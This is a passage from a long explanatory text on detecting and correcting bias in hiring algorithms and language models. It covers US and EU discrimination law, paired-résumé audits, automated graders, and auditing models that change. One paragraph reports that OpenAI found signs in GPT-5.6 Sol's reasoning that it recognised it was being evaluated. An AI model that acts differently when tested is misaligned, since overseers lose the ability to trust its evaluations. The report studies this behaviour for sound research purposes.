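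Rollback works well when an update caused the gap, but it does nothing in the certificate case because the old version can't recognize the new certificate either. Withdrawing the system is possible only if something can replace it. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, but an employer that has dismissed the recruiters who read applications may have no other process ready.

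## Whether the law allows the correction

Kim's 2017 defense of later correction focused more on whether an employer may change its tool than on how, but the legality of a change depends heavily on the method. Under US employment law, an employer can repair an input that wrongly holds back one group, but it generally can't lower the passing score for that group alone. Several common techniques fall between these two, and no court had ruled on them when Kim published *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Bent took a stricter view of some of them in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). The table gives a rough ranking based on both articles and the court decisions they discuss.

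| Correction to the screener | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or remove an unjustified input for future applicants | Low | The new rule is the same for everyone, and nobody had relied on the old one |
| Train many models and keep an accurate one with a small gap | Low to moderate | No model uses race, but the employer chooses between them by racial results |
| Use group membership in training but not in decisions | Uncertain | Much depends on whether the aim is accuracy or equal selection rates |
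| Set a different threshold for each group | High | Title VII forbids it for employment tests |

### The ban on adjusting scores

Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to stop race-norming, the practice of grading people of different races by different standards. The amendment bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cutoff scores, or "otherwise alter[ing] the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

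Bent shows how far the ban goes with an imaginary city that promotes firefighters using a written test and a field test. The city finds that the written test predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and that the reverse is true of the field test. It wants to weight the written test at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else. This might well predict performance better for both groups, but it would still be illegal, and according to Bent, neither a legitimate business reason nor a valid affirmative action plan would excuse it. Courts have been more lenient about fitness tests, accepting standards such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, reasoning that the two are equally demanding.

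It is unclear whether a hiring algorithm counts as an "employment related test." Kim suggests that a model might not be one if it relies on existing information, such as a résumé, and doesn't score the applicant's performance on a task. A screener that scores answers to a questionnaire looks more like a test. Even if an employer showed that its algorithm wasn't a test, separate thresholds designed to produce fixed proportions would resemble a quota, and the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply. The Fairlearn tool described earlier, which sets a threshold for each group, is therefore a poor choice for hiring in the United States. The score ban doesn't cover lenders or hospitals, but other discrimination laws do.

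### Repairing inputs and choosing between models

Kim gives the example of a company whose supervisors consistently give Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. If the company removes those ratings from the training data, it acts with race in mind, but it judges every applicant by the same model. As in the call-center example, any white applicants who do worse lose only an advantage that Kim considers unfair. The same reasoning applies to choosing a less biased target or collecting more data on a group that the training data underrepresent.

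Bent accepts that an employer may redesign a test to reduce its racial impact, as long as the new design treats everyone alike. On either view, teaching the screener to recognize group B's new certificate is a correction with little legal risk.

The rival-firm case has no comparable fault to repair, but the employer could recruit more widely. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool of qualified applicants, and a man who wanted the job sued after a woman got it. A federal appeals court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people was not a harm the law recognized.

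Whether the law allows choosing between models is less certain. Kim sees no problem if a designer measures the gap, finds which inputs contribute to it and removes those that have no good justification. Kim is less sure about software that keeps removing inputs or adjusting the model until the gap is small enough. Bent points out that an employer could describe this as a series of lawful steps, in which it tries a neutral method, checks the result against the four-fifths rule and tries another method if the first fails. But a search that ends only when a result passes the rule could also look like a quota system. The stopping rule that Hays and colleagues propose may be easier to defend, because it doesn't require a particular ratio between the groups.

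### Using group membership in training

Vendors of hiring tools often advertise that their models use race during training but not when they score applicants. Kim considers this distinction a reasonable start but a poor final test. A designer could use race in training to find characteristics that identify Black applicants, then build a model that rejects people who have them. This would be disparate treatment even though the finished model had no access to race.

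Conversely, a model may need to know a person's race to be accurate. For example, unstable housing might be a weaker sign of future crime among minority defendants than among white ones. A model that must give it the same weight for everyone would then overestimate the risk for minority defendants. Kim argues that using race to avoid this error should be lawful, because it doesn't push the results toward fixed proportions or consistently favor one race. However, the score ban forbids different weights in Bent's firefighter exam, which has much the same structure. Kim's argument is therefore more useful for systems outside hiring.

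Kim advises that designers are safer if they can give a substantive reason for each choice they make in training. An employer that reweights its data only to equalize selection rates risks a lawsuit, while one with evidence that its records undervalued group B has a better case, because it is correcting an error.

### Whether there is a "true" model

Bent's main example is an employer that adds a fairness constraint to its hiring algorithm, so that the algorithm picks good employees subject to some limit on unfairness between groups. If a rejected candidate sued, Bent thinks the candidate could probably establish disparate treatment, at least before the employer offers a defense, because a person deliberately wrote the constraint and *Ricci* held that a good motive does not make a race-based action neutral. To prove that race made the difference, the candidate's lawyers could obtain the program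 and its data, remove the constraint and run the model again. If the candidate then passed, that would be unusually strong evidence.

Kim objects that this experiment treats the unconstrained model as the correct one. Designers must choose a target, a dataset and a type of model, and different choices lead to different results for the same person. Even the random selection of training records can change who passes. In one study that Kim cites, removing a single person from the training data surprisingly often changed the result for someone else. If the designers had ignored race, they might have built any of several equally good models, so nobody can know whether the candidate would have passed.

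Kim concludes that removing unfairness from a model is not affirmative action, because there was no neutral allocation to depart from. The employer should therefore not need a special justification. Justice Lewis Powell made a related point in a footnote to a 1978 Supreme Court opinion on university admissions. He wrote that there might be no preference if a university considered race only to correct established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance.

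This argument is strongest when a model is first designed. Once a system is in use, the new version can be compared with a specific earlier one, which an employer that keeps good records will have stored. Suppose the employer in the certificate case has room for 760 interviews per 2,000 applicants, which is how many the faulty screener passes. After the repair, 900 would pass, so the employer raises the threshold for everyone until only 760 do. If each group gets half the places, 380 people from group A pass instead of 450. Anyone with access to the files could run the old version on the same applicants and name the 70 who lost interviews.

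Kim's point about unfair advantages applies to those 70 people too, but it depends on the employer having found a fault. It would not justify a looser threshold for group B in the rival-firm case.

### Affirmative action as a defense

If a court found disparate treatment, the employer could defend itself by showing a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Bent doubts that employers could often show this. A model built to predict good performance is arguably job-related by definition. Bent also assumes that a fairness constraint always makes a model less accurate, so the fairer model would not be an equally valid alternative. But an employer can sometimes narrow a gap between groups without losing accuracy.

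Bent considers voluntary affirmative action a more promising defense. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan by Kaiser Aluminum to reserve at least half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the skilled jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local labor force. The plan was to last until the two figures roughly matched. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court upheld a plan that took account of sex in promotions. Under these decisions, a plan must respond to a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and must not unnecessarily harm other workers. If it reserves a set number of places, it must also be temporary.

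An employer correcting drift may not meet the first condition, because a screener can become unfair to a group that is already well represented in the company. Bent proposed extending the defense to employers who can show that an uncorrected algorithm would probably produce a disparity. EEOC guidance supported this proposal by allowing employers to act on potential adverse impact, but the agency rescinded that guidance on June 30, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). *Weber* and *Johnson* remain in force unless the Supreme Court overrules them, but Bent's extension is now harder to defend.

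### The federal government's change of position

In April 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give less priority to disparate impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). A year later, the government began to argue that requiring companies to prevent disparate impact could itself be discriminatory.

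The first target was a Colorado law on algorithms used in areas such as hiring and lending. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A state could answer the second objection by deleting the exemption, but the first, if accepted, would threaten almost any legal duty to correct a disparity. Colorado has since repealed the law's assessment duty.

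On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel made a similar argument about federal law in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that liability for unequal results, regardless of likely intent, pushed employers to make decisions by race.

The opinion leans heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. Scalia wrote that disparate impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales," and that the government may not require private employers to discriminate if it may not do so itself. He also suggested that the rules might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Scalia offered this only as a possible defense of the law and thought that the provisions were arguably too broad to fit it. The office adopts it as the correct reading of Title VII, with these consequences for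 a lawsuit:

- The employer has to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
- The applicant must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity.
- The applicant must also identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, that is not enough.

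According to the office, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This claim is especially important for monitoring. It could make wider recruitment unlawful, and perhaps some repairs that Kim and Bent both regard as safe. The office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, and a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito from the Court's refusal to hear another case. The passage it quotes from *Callais* concerns government decisions, and the office extends it to decisions made at the government's behest. The opinion does not discuss the *Ricci* majority's statement that employers may consider fairness to every racial group when they design a test.

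Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Title VII has never covered only intentional discrimination, since the original text also banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They point out that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and that the majority had already reconciled the two parts of the statute. They also object that the opinion gives no evidence that disparate impact rules push employers to decide by race. Burrows (2026) adds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

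The former officials have the stronger argument about the statute. Since 1991, it has required an employer whose practice causes a disparate impact to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That requirement is hard to reconcile with presuming that tests are job-related. The constitutional question is less settled. The *Ricci* majority declined to answer it, and in a 2015 housing case the Court warned that disparate impact liability without adequate limits could raise serious constitutional problems.

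### What still binds employers

An agency's opinion can change which cases the government brings, but it can't repeal a statute or overrule a court.

| Source | Current position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Bans disparate treatment, unjustified disparate impact and score adjustment | Binds employers, and applicants can sue |
| Supreme Court decisions | *Ricci*, *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand | Bind lower courts and agencies |
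| Office of Legal Counsel opinion | Reads disparate impact narrowly | Guides federal enforcement but does not bind courts |
| Uniform Guidelines | Awaiting rescission | Describe how agencies assess tests, but are not a statute |
| State and local law | May match or exceed Title VII | Binds employers regardless of federal policy |

Lawyers disagree about how widely the opinion applies within the government. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Neither treats it as a court ruling.

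As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have issued its planned final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. But in October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission will also stop bringing disparate impact cases.

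A private employer is therefore less likely to face a federal lawsuit over a disparity, but it may have to defend a correction against federal officials who think its purpose was racial balance. A company that hires nationally could have to justify an uncorrected disparity to a state agency while also defending its correction of a similar one to a federal agency.

### What monitoring records can prove

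An employer that monitors its screener creates evidence that either side can use. If the employer finds a gap and does nothing, a rejected applicant from group B can use the figures to begin a disparate impact case. If it has also tested a repaired version on stored applications, its files may contain the less discriminatory alternative that plaintiffs usually struggle to find. That alternative matters even under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading, because the office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of intentional discrimination.

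If the employer does act, a rejected applicant from group A can use the same files against it. A memo stating the goal of returning group B's selection rate to 45% is evidence of a racial target, and the stored copy of the old model shows who lost a place.

An employer that avoids measuring the gap can still be liable for disparate impact, and an applicant who sues can ask for the records needed to calculate it. Meanwhile, the number of people wrongly rejected keeps growing. Some companies have lawyers commission their audits to keep the results confidential. Legal privilege can protect the lawyers' advice, but not the facts about whom the screener selected.

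Measuring disparities is fairly safe legally. Kim distinguishes collecting racial data from using race to decide about individuals, and cites a court that rejected a challenge to the race question in the US census. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the EEOC's guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice, but it doesn't say that employers are forbidden to measure disparities. The EEOC has voted to propose ending the workforce demographic reports that employers must file with the government, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Ending that requirement would not stop employers from keeping their own records.

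The employer can best protect itself by recording what caused the gap and why it made the correction. In the certificate case, the employer can show that the screener was rejecting qualified applicants because it didn't recognize a valid certificate. That is a reason to fix the screener whatever the applicants' race, so it should satisfy Kim and Bent and has a reasonable chance of satisfying the Office of Legal Counsel. In the rival-firm case, the records would show no fault in the screener, and the employer would have little justification for a looser threshold for group B except wanting equal numbers.

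State law can also give employers a reason to test for bias. Under California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, evidence of bias testing is relevant to a discrimination case, including the results and how the employer responded to them. A company that finds a problem and ignores it therefore benefits less from having tested.

### Duties and limits in EU law

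European Union law is more supportive of detecting bias, but it also restricts preferential treatment. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and doesn't require intent. The AI Act goes further, with a coming duty to look for and reduce bias in hiring data and limited permission to use sensitive data for that purpose.

Being allowed to use the data does not make it legal to favor a group, however. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that made an exception when an individual man's circumstances justified choosing him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate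 of the underrepresented sex.

These cases concerned how public employers treated men and women, and none involved an algorithm. But they suggest that an EU employer could correct the certificate error with little difficulty, while an automatic lower threshold for one sex would be hard to defend. An EU employer therefore has a clearer duty to look for bias than an American one, but faces a similar problem if it can close the gap only by treating the groups differently.

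## Tracking bias in products built on language models

The employer in the hiring example could replace its screener with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. The employer would write instructions, attach each résumé and ask for a decision. Most employers would rent the model from a vendor such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They could still count the applicants it passes, but they would have less control over the model.

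A language model can pass or reject an applicant, but it can also write a summary of them or suggest a salary, so someone has to decide what to score in the text. The model also usually picks each word partly at random, so the same résumé may pass one time and fail the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

The employer's instructions to the model also affect the results, so a vendor's test of the model alone may not apply to the finished product. Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) that earlier research found that telling a model to ignore discrimination-related content can even widen a racial gap.

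The vendor can also change or withdraw the model. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the vendors had retired two of them, and a hosting service had stopped offering a third through the type of access the study used. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced the switch in a changelog, but customers could not see it in the model's responses.

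### The paired test

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. The same method works on a language model:

1. Collect realistic résumés, including borderline ones. A name can't change the result for an applicant whom the model would always pass.
2. Make two copies of each, with a name typical of group A on one and a name typical of group B on the other. Use many names, so that the result doesn't depend on the associations of a few.
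3. Submit each copy separately, in random order, with the instructions and settings used for real applicants.
4. Record the answer, the date and the model version that the vendor reports.
5. Count the pairs in which only group A's copy passed (*b*) and those in which only group B's copy passed (*c*).

The gap in selection rates is (*b* − *c*) ÷ the number of pairs. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain it:

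χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the answers aren't yes or no, the tester can compare the two numbers, such as ratings or salaries, or have people or another model grade the two texts.

A third copy of a résumé, with no name on it, shows whether a model penalizes or rewards names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used this control and found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a name from any of three racial groups than with no name. A Claude model scored two well-qualified résumés higher with any of the names than without one. Comparing only the groups with each other could miss both effects.

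Suppose the employer runs 1,000 pairs on its current model and again on the vendor's new version:

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Only group A's copy passes | 40 | 33 |
| Only group B's copy passes | 20 | 27 |
| Both pass or both fail | 940 | 940 |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| McNemar's χ² | 6.02 | 0.42 |

The update may not have fixed the problem, even though the old version has a statistically significant gap and the new one doesn't. The gap shrank by only 1.4 points, and the standard error of that change is about 1.1 points if the two runs are independent, so chance alone would produce a change that large about 20% of the time. The employer has to test the change itself, preferably by comparing the two versions on each résumé. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 Instant uses a paired McNemar test to compare the model with its predecessor, though on prohibited content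 rather than bias.

### How many pairs and repetitions

For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of pairs needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × share of pairs with different results ÷ gap²

If 6% of pairs get different results, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,200 pairs, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,700. Detecting a 2-point change between versions takes about 2,400 pairs on each version. With real applicants and selection rates near 45%, the employer would need about 9,700 people from each group to detect a 2-point gap. Pairing is more efficient because it removes the differences between applicants.

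Repeating the same pair helps less than adding new ones. If the employer runs 100 pairs ten times each, and the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 results give as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270, independent pairs. Repetition is more useful for measuring how a name affects one résumé. Distinguishing a 60% chance of passing from a 50% chance takes about 385 runs with each name.

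An employer that reruns a bias test every month and whenever the model changes will eventually get a false alarm unless it uses a sequential test.

### Fourteen models and the same résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, with the temperature set to zero. A second test, with 48,048 pairs, compared men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

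The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points, passing only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. An earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for testing many models. The table shows five of the 14 models; positive gaps favor white or male names.

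| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The bias therefore changed direction, and in one recent OpenAI model it was too small to detect. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is limited. Models from the same period also differed a great deal. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model favored Black names by 3.01 points, while a larger Llama model released four months later had no significant gap. An employer switching between these two Llama models would have seen as large a change as an employer switching from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's 2024 model, which favored Black names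 by 0.61 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, which developers use to shape a model's responses after it has learned from text, first overcorrected the bias and then reduced it. They did not test this explanation. The researchers gave the models only each job's title, company, location and date, so the gaps might differ if an employer supplied a full job description.

### The same test a year later

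Facchini tracked models by repeating one test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each model read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles varied the founder's name and university. In each run, a model evaluated 216 profiles 25 times each, giving 5,400 answers.

The main measure was the advantage in investment that founders from elite universities received. Education is not a protected trait, and Facchini doesn't argue that the advantage is unfair, but it was large enough to track from one model to the next. The table gives it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average investments divided by the standard deviation.

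| Model or vendor | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, same version throughout | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google, three successive models | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek, old model then successor | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, old model then successor | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 0.71 | 0.88 |

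Every model favored elite founders every time, but whether the bias grew can depend on the unit of measurement. Mistral's *d* more than doubled, although the gap in euros fell slightly, from about €24,000 to €20,000. The new model's investments varied much less, so a similar gap produced a larger *d*. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. A customer that reran the old audit and checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have thought most of the bias had gone.

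The GPT-4.1 comparison is the most direct test of whether an audit's findings last, because Facchini requested the same dated version with identical prompts each time. A joint test of nine effects, covering founders' gender, origin and education, showed that the overall pattern had changed within a year (*p* = 0.005). It is less clear which effects changed. An advantage for French names disappeared, and this change was highly significant when Facchini treated every answer as separate evidence. It was not significant after correction when the analysis accounted for the answers coming from only 36 names, six of them French. Testing more names would have clarified this more than repeating the prompts more often.

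In the October run, a few weeks later, GPT-4.1's results had hardly changed, but the advantage in GPT-5.6 Sol had halved. GPT-5.6 Sol had also varied by about as much within a single run in September, so Facchini regards it as unstable rather than drifting. An employer should test the version it currently uses at least twice before attributing a difference to an update.

The study has other limits. The 2025 records do not include which model answered, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced it. Facchini also formed the hypotheses about drift after collecting the first two rounds of data.

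An employer can compare the old and new versions more cleanly by running both on the same day, but it may not have long to do so. OpenAI promises in its policy to give six months' notice before it shuts down a model of this kind, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, which it plans to shut down in January 2027.

The studies show no general trend toward less bias. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models to invent people and measured how strongly traits such as ethnicity were associated with the rest of each description. On most measures, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

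### How OpenAI measures bias linked to users' names

Most people who use a chatbot are not asking it to judge someone else, so *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* studies whether a chatbot treats its own users differently. OpenAI's researchers took real requests and compared the answers ChatGPT gave when given different names for the user. Live traffic alone wasn't enough for this comparison because each user has one name, and people with different names may ask for different things. To protect privacy, the researchers used GPT-4o to analyze the chats and report only general patterns.

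OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes tests of whether a user's name changes the answers, across six models and millions of requests. The quality of the answers did not depend on the name. When GPT-4o compared the answers, it flagged differences that reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. Open-ended tasks, especially requests to write a story, were the most affected.

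OpenAI has since turned the method into a routine test of new models. It uses more than 600 conversations in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request. OpenAI chose requests that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini. Because it considers them about ten times harder than normal use, it divides each score by ten. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives these results:

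| Model | Estimated rate of biased differences |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so the figures show no clear improvement. They also aren't comparable with the 0.1% from 2024, which came from real requests. Dividing by ten assumes that the relationship between hard and ordinary requests is the same for every model, but OpenAI selected the hard ones using an older model. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6, with GPT-4o still as the grader.

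### Political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
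- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of live traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 10% of political responses were biased. OpenAI does not report the rate among political responses, which a user who asks about politics would care about more.

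Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025. It measures this bias by checking whether a model responds differently to paired requests on the same topic from opposing political sides.

### When a model grades a model

No team of people could read millions of chats, so developers depend on automated graders. OpenAI compared its grader's ratings with people's ratings on a set of public chats. The ratings agreed more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones, so the low rates OpenAI measured for racial stereotypes are less reliable.

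Even a very accurate grader can overestimate how common something rare is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses contain a harmful stereotype. A grader that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest is right 99.5% of the time, but it flags about 590 responses, nearly six times the true number. OpenAI's name study reduces this problem by looking for stereotypes beyond what chance would produce, which removes errors that are equally likely in either direction. The method can't remove consistent errors, such as when the grader misses a stereotype because it learned from similar text.

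Regrading the same answers with another company's model can expose some of these errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a test in which GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 prompts after a Claude model had graded them. The grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders used different standards of fairness, so a developer that switches graders between versions can create an apparent change in bias.

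OpenAI also wrote the definition of bias, chose the questions and had a GPT-5 model grade GPT-5 models. The results are useful for comparing versions of OpenAI's models under one set of rules, but are weak evidence that the product is unbiased by anyone else's standard. Regular human checks of a fresh random sample would show whether the grader still works on new models.

### Whether fixed test prompts still predict behavior

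Testing every version with the same prompts makes the results comparable, but the prompts may become less informative over time. Users start asking for different things, and a developer may train new models, deliberately or not, to do well on those prompts.

Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. OpenAI had another model read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it was being evaluated. These signs were more common than in GPT-5.5 on a set of tests, especially frequent on impossible coding tasks, and very rare when OpenAI simulated ordinary use. OpenAI did not report a figure for the name test, so the finding is a reason to treat that test's results with caution but doesn't show that they are wrong.

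Results also depend on how the question is posed. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered test of models on hiring, lending and medical triage. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after statistical correction. Asking a model to rank applications rather than rate them had effects about as large as those of the demographic signals.

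Facchini's results suggest that testing with a fixed prompt predicts the direction of a bias better than its size. Six models each judged six startups, and elite founders had the advantage in 35 of the 36 combinations. But for the five models that always favored them, the advantage was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for some startups as for others.

One way to answer the objection is to test on recent real requests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often it would produce prohibited content on a sample resembling real traffic, with users' identities removed. An employer could test for bias in a similar way by swapping the names on recent applications. It should also keep a fixed set of test prompts, because if the prompts change every time, a different result could come from either the model or the prompts.

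A test that measures only the average gap between groups can also miss bias that affects individual applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) analyzed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing the name had little effect on the facts in a summary, but it slightly altered the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, these changes helped some applicants and hurt others without consistently favoring a group. An employer can look for such effects by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in name, along with pairs that are identical. If 15% of the pairs with different names get different results, but only 6% of the identical pairs do, names are affecting decisions even if the average gap is zero.

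A test that changes only the name on each résumé would miss the certificate problem in the hiring example, because both copies would list the same unrecognized certificate. The employer would see a gap only in the selection rates of real applicants.

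## What an outside auditor can certify about a changing system

An employer can rerun its tests for as long as it uses a model, but an outside auditor usually tests one version on one set of people and then leaves. The owner may change the system the next day. Facchini therefore calls an audit result a dated claim. An auditor would have measured the hiring screener's impact ratio as 1.00 at release. The ratio fell to 0.69 when a rival firm hired away qualified applicants, although the employer had changed nothing.

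Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied what an audit still guarantees if the owner later changes the model. Suppose 1,000 people from group B might apply, and an auditor submits a random 500 of them to the screener, which passes 45%. This is a good estimate of the current pass rate for the whole group. But the audit results are also consistent with any later model that gives the same answers for those 500 people, including one that rejects the other 500 and so passes only 22.5% of group B.

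Yan and Zhang propose choosing the test cases so that any model of a known type that gives the same answers to them must also have nearly the same gap. The audit result then holds as long as those answers stay the same. However, requiring the same answers rules out many repairs. Teaching the screener to recognize group B's new college certificate, for instance, would change its answers for many of the people in the test.

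### Certifying a range of updates

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, raise a similar objection. An auditor who follows Yan and Zhang's method needs about as many queries as it would take to reconstruct the model, which leaves the owner almost no room to change it. They propose asking the owner in advance what it may switch to:

1. The owner provides a random sample of cases with the current model's decision on each. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model made the decisions.
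2. The owner describes the set of models it may adopt later, such as all neural networks of a certain size.
3. The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates between two groups.
4. The auditor finds the models in the owner's set that have the same gap, within a chosen tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call these the prospect class.

Suppose the current gap is 2 points, the tolerance is 1 point, and the owner is considering four replacements with gaps of 0, 1.5, 2.4 and 6 points. The prospect class contains only the models with gaps of 1.5 and 2.4 points. It excludes the model with no gap, the fairest by this metric, because the method certifies that the gap will stay within 1 point of its current value, not that the system is fair. For the same reason, if the audited model had a 14-point gap, a replacement that fixed it would fall outside the certification.

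Formally, for a model *f*,

gap(*f*) = |P(*f* selects a person, given group A) − P(*f* selects a person, given group B)|

If *F* is the owner's set and *f*\* is the model in it whose gap is closest to the audited one, then

prospect class = all *f* in *F* with |gap(*f*) − gap(*f*\*)| ≤ ε

The auditor finds one such model in a weak audit and all of them in a strong audit, accepting a small probability, δ, of being wrong by more than ε. The formula measures only the size of the gap, not its direction, so a model that favors group A by 5 points counts as equivalent to one that favors group B by 5 points.

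If the owner's set contains *N* models, a weak audit needs a number of samples on the order of

(18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8*N* ÷ δ)

With a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 70,000 samples for 100 models and 103,000 for 10,000 models. Allowing 100 times as many models therefore increases the sample size by about half, while halving the tolerance quadruples it. Estimating only the current screener's gap to within 5 points takes about 760 applicants from each group. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit might need far fewer samples, but an employer with 500 applicants a month would take more than 11 years to collect 70,000.

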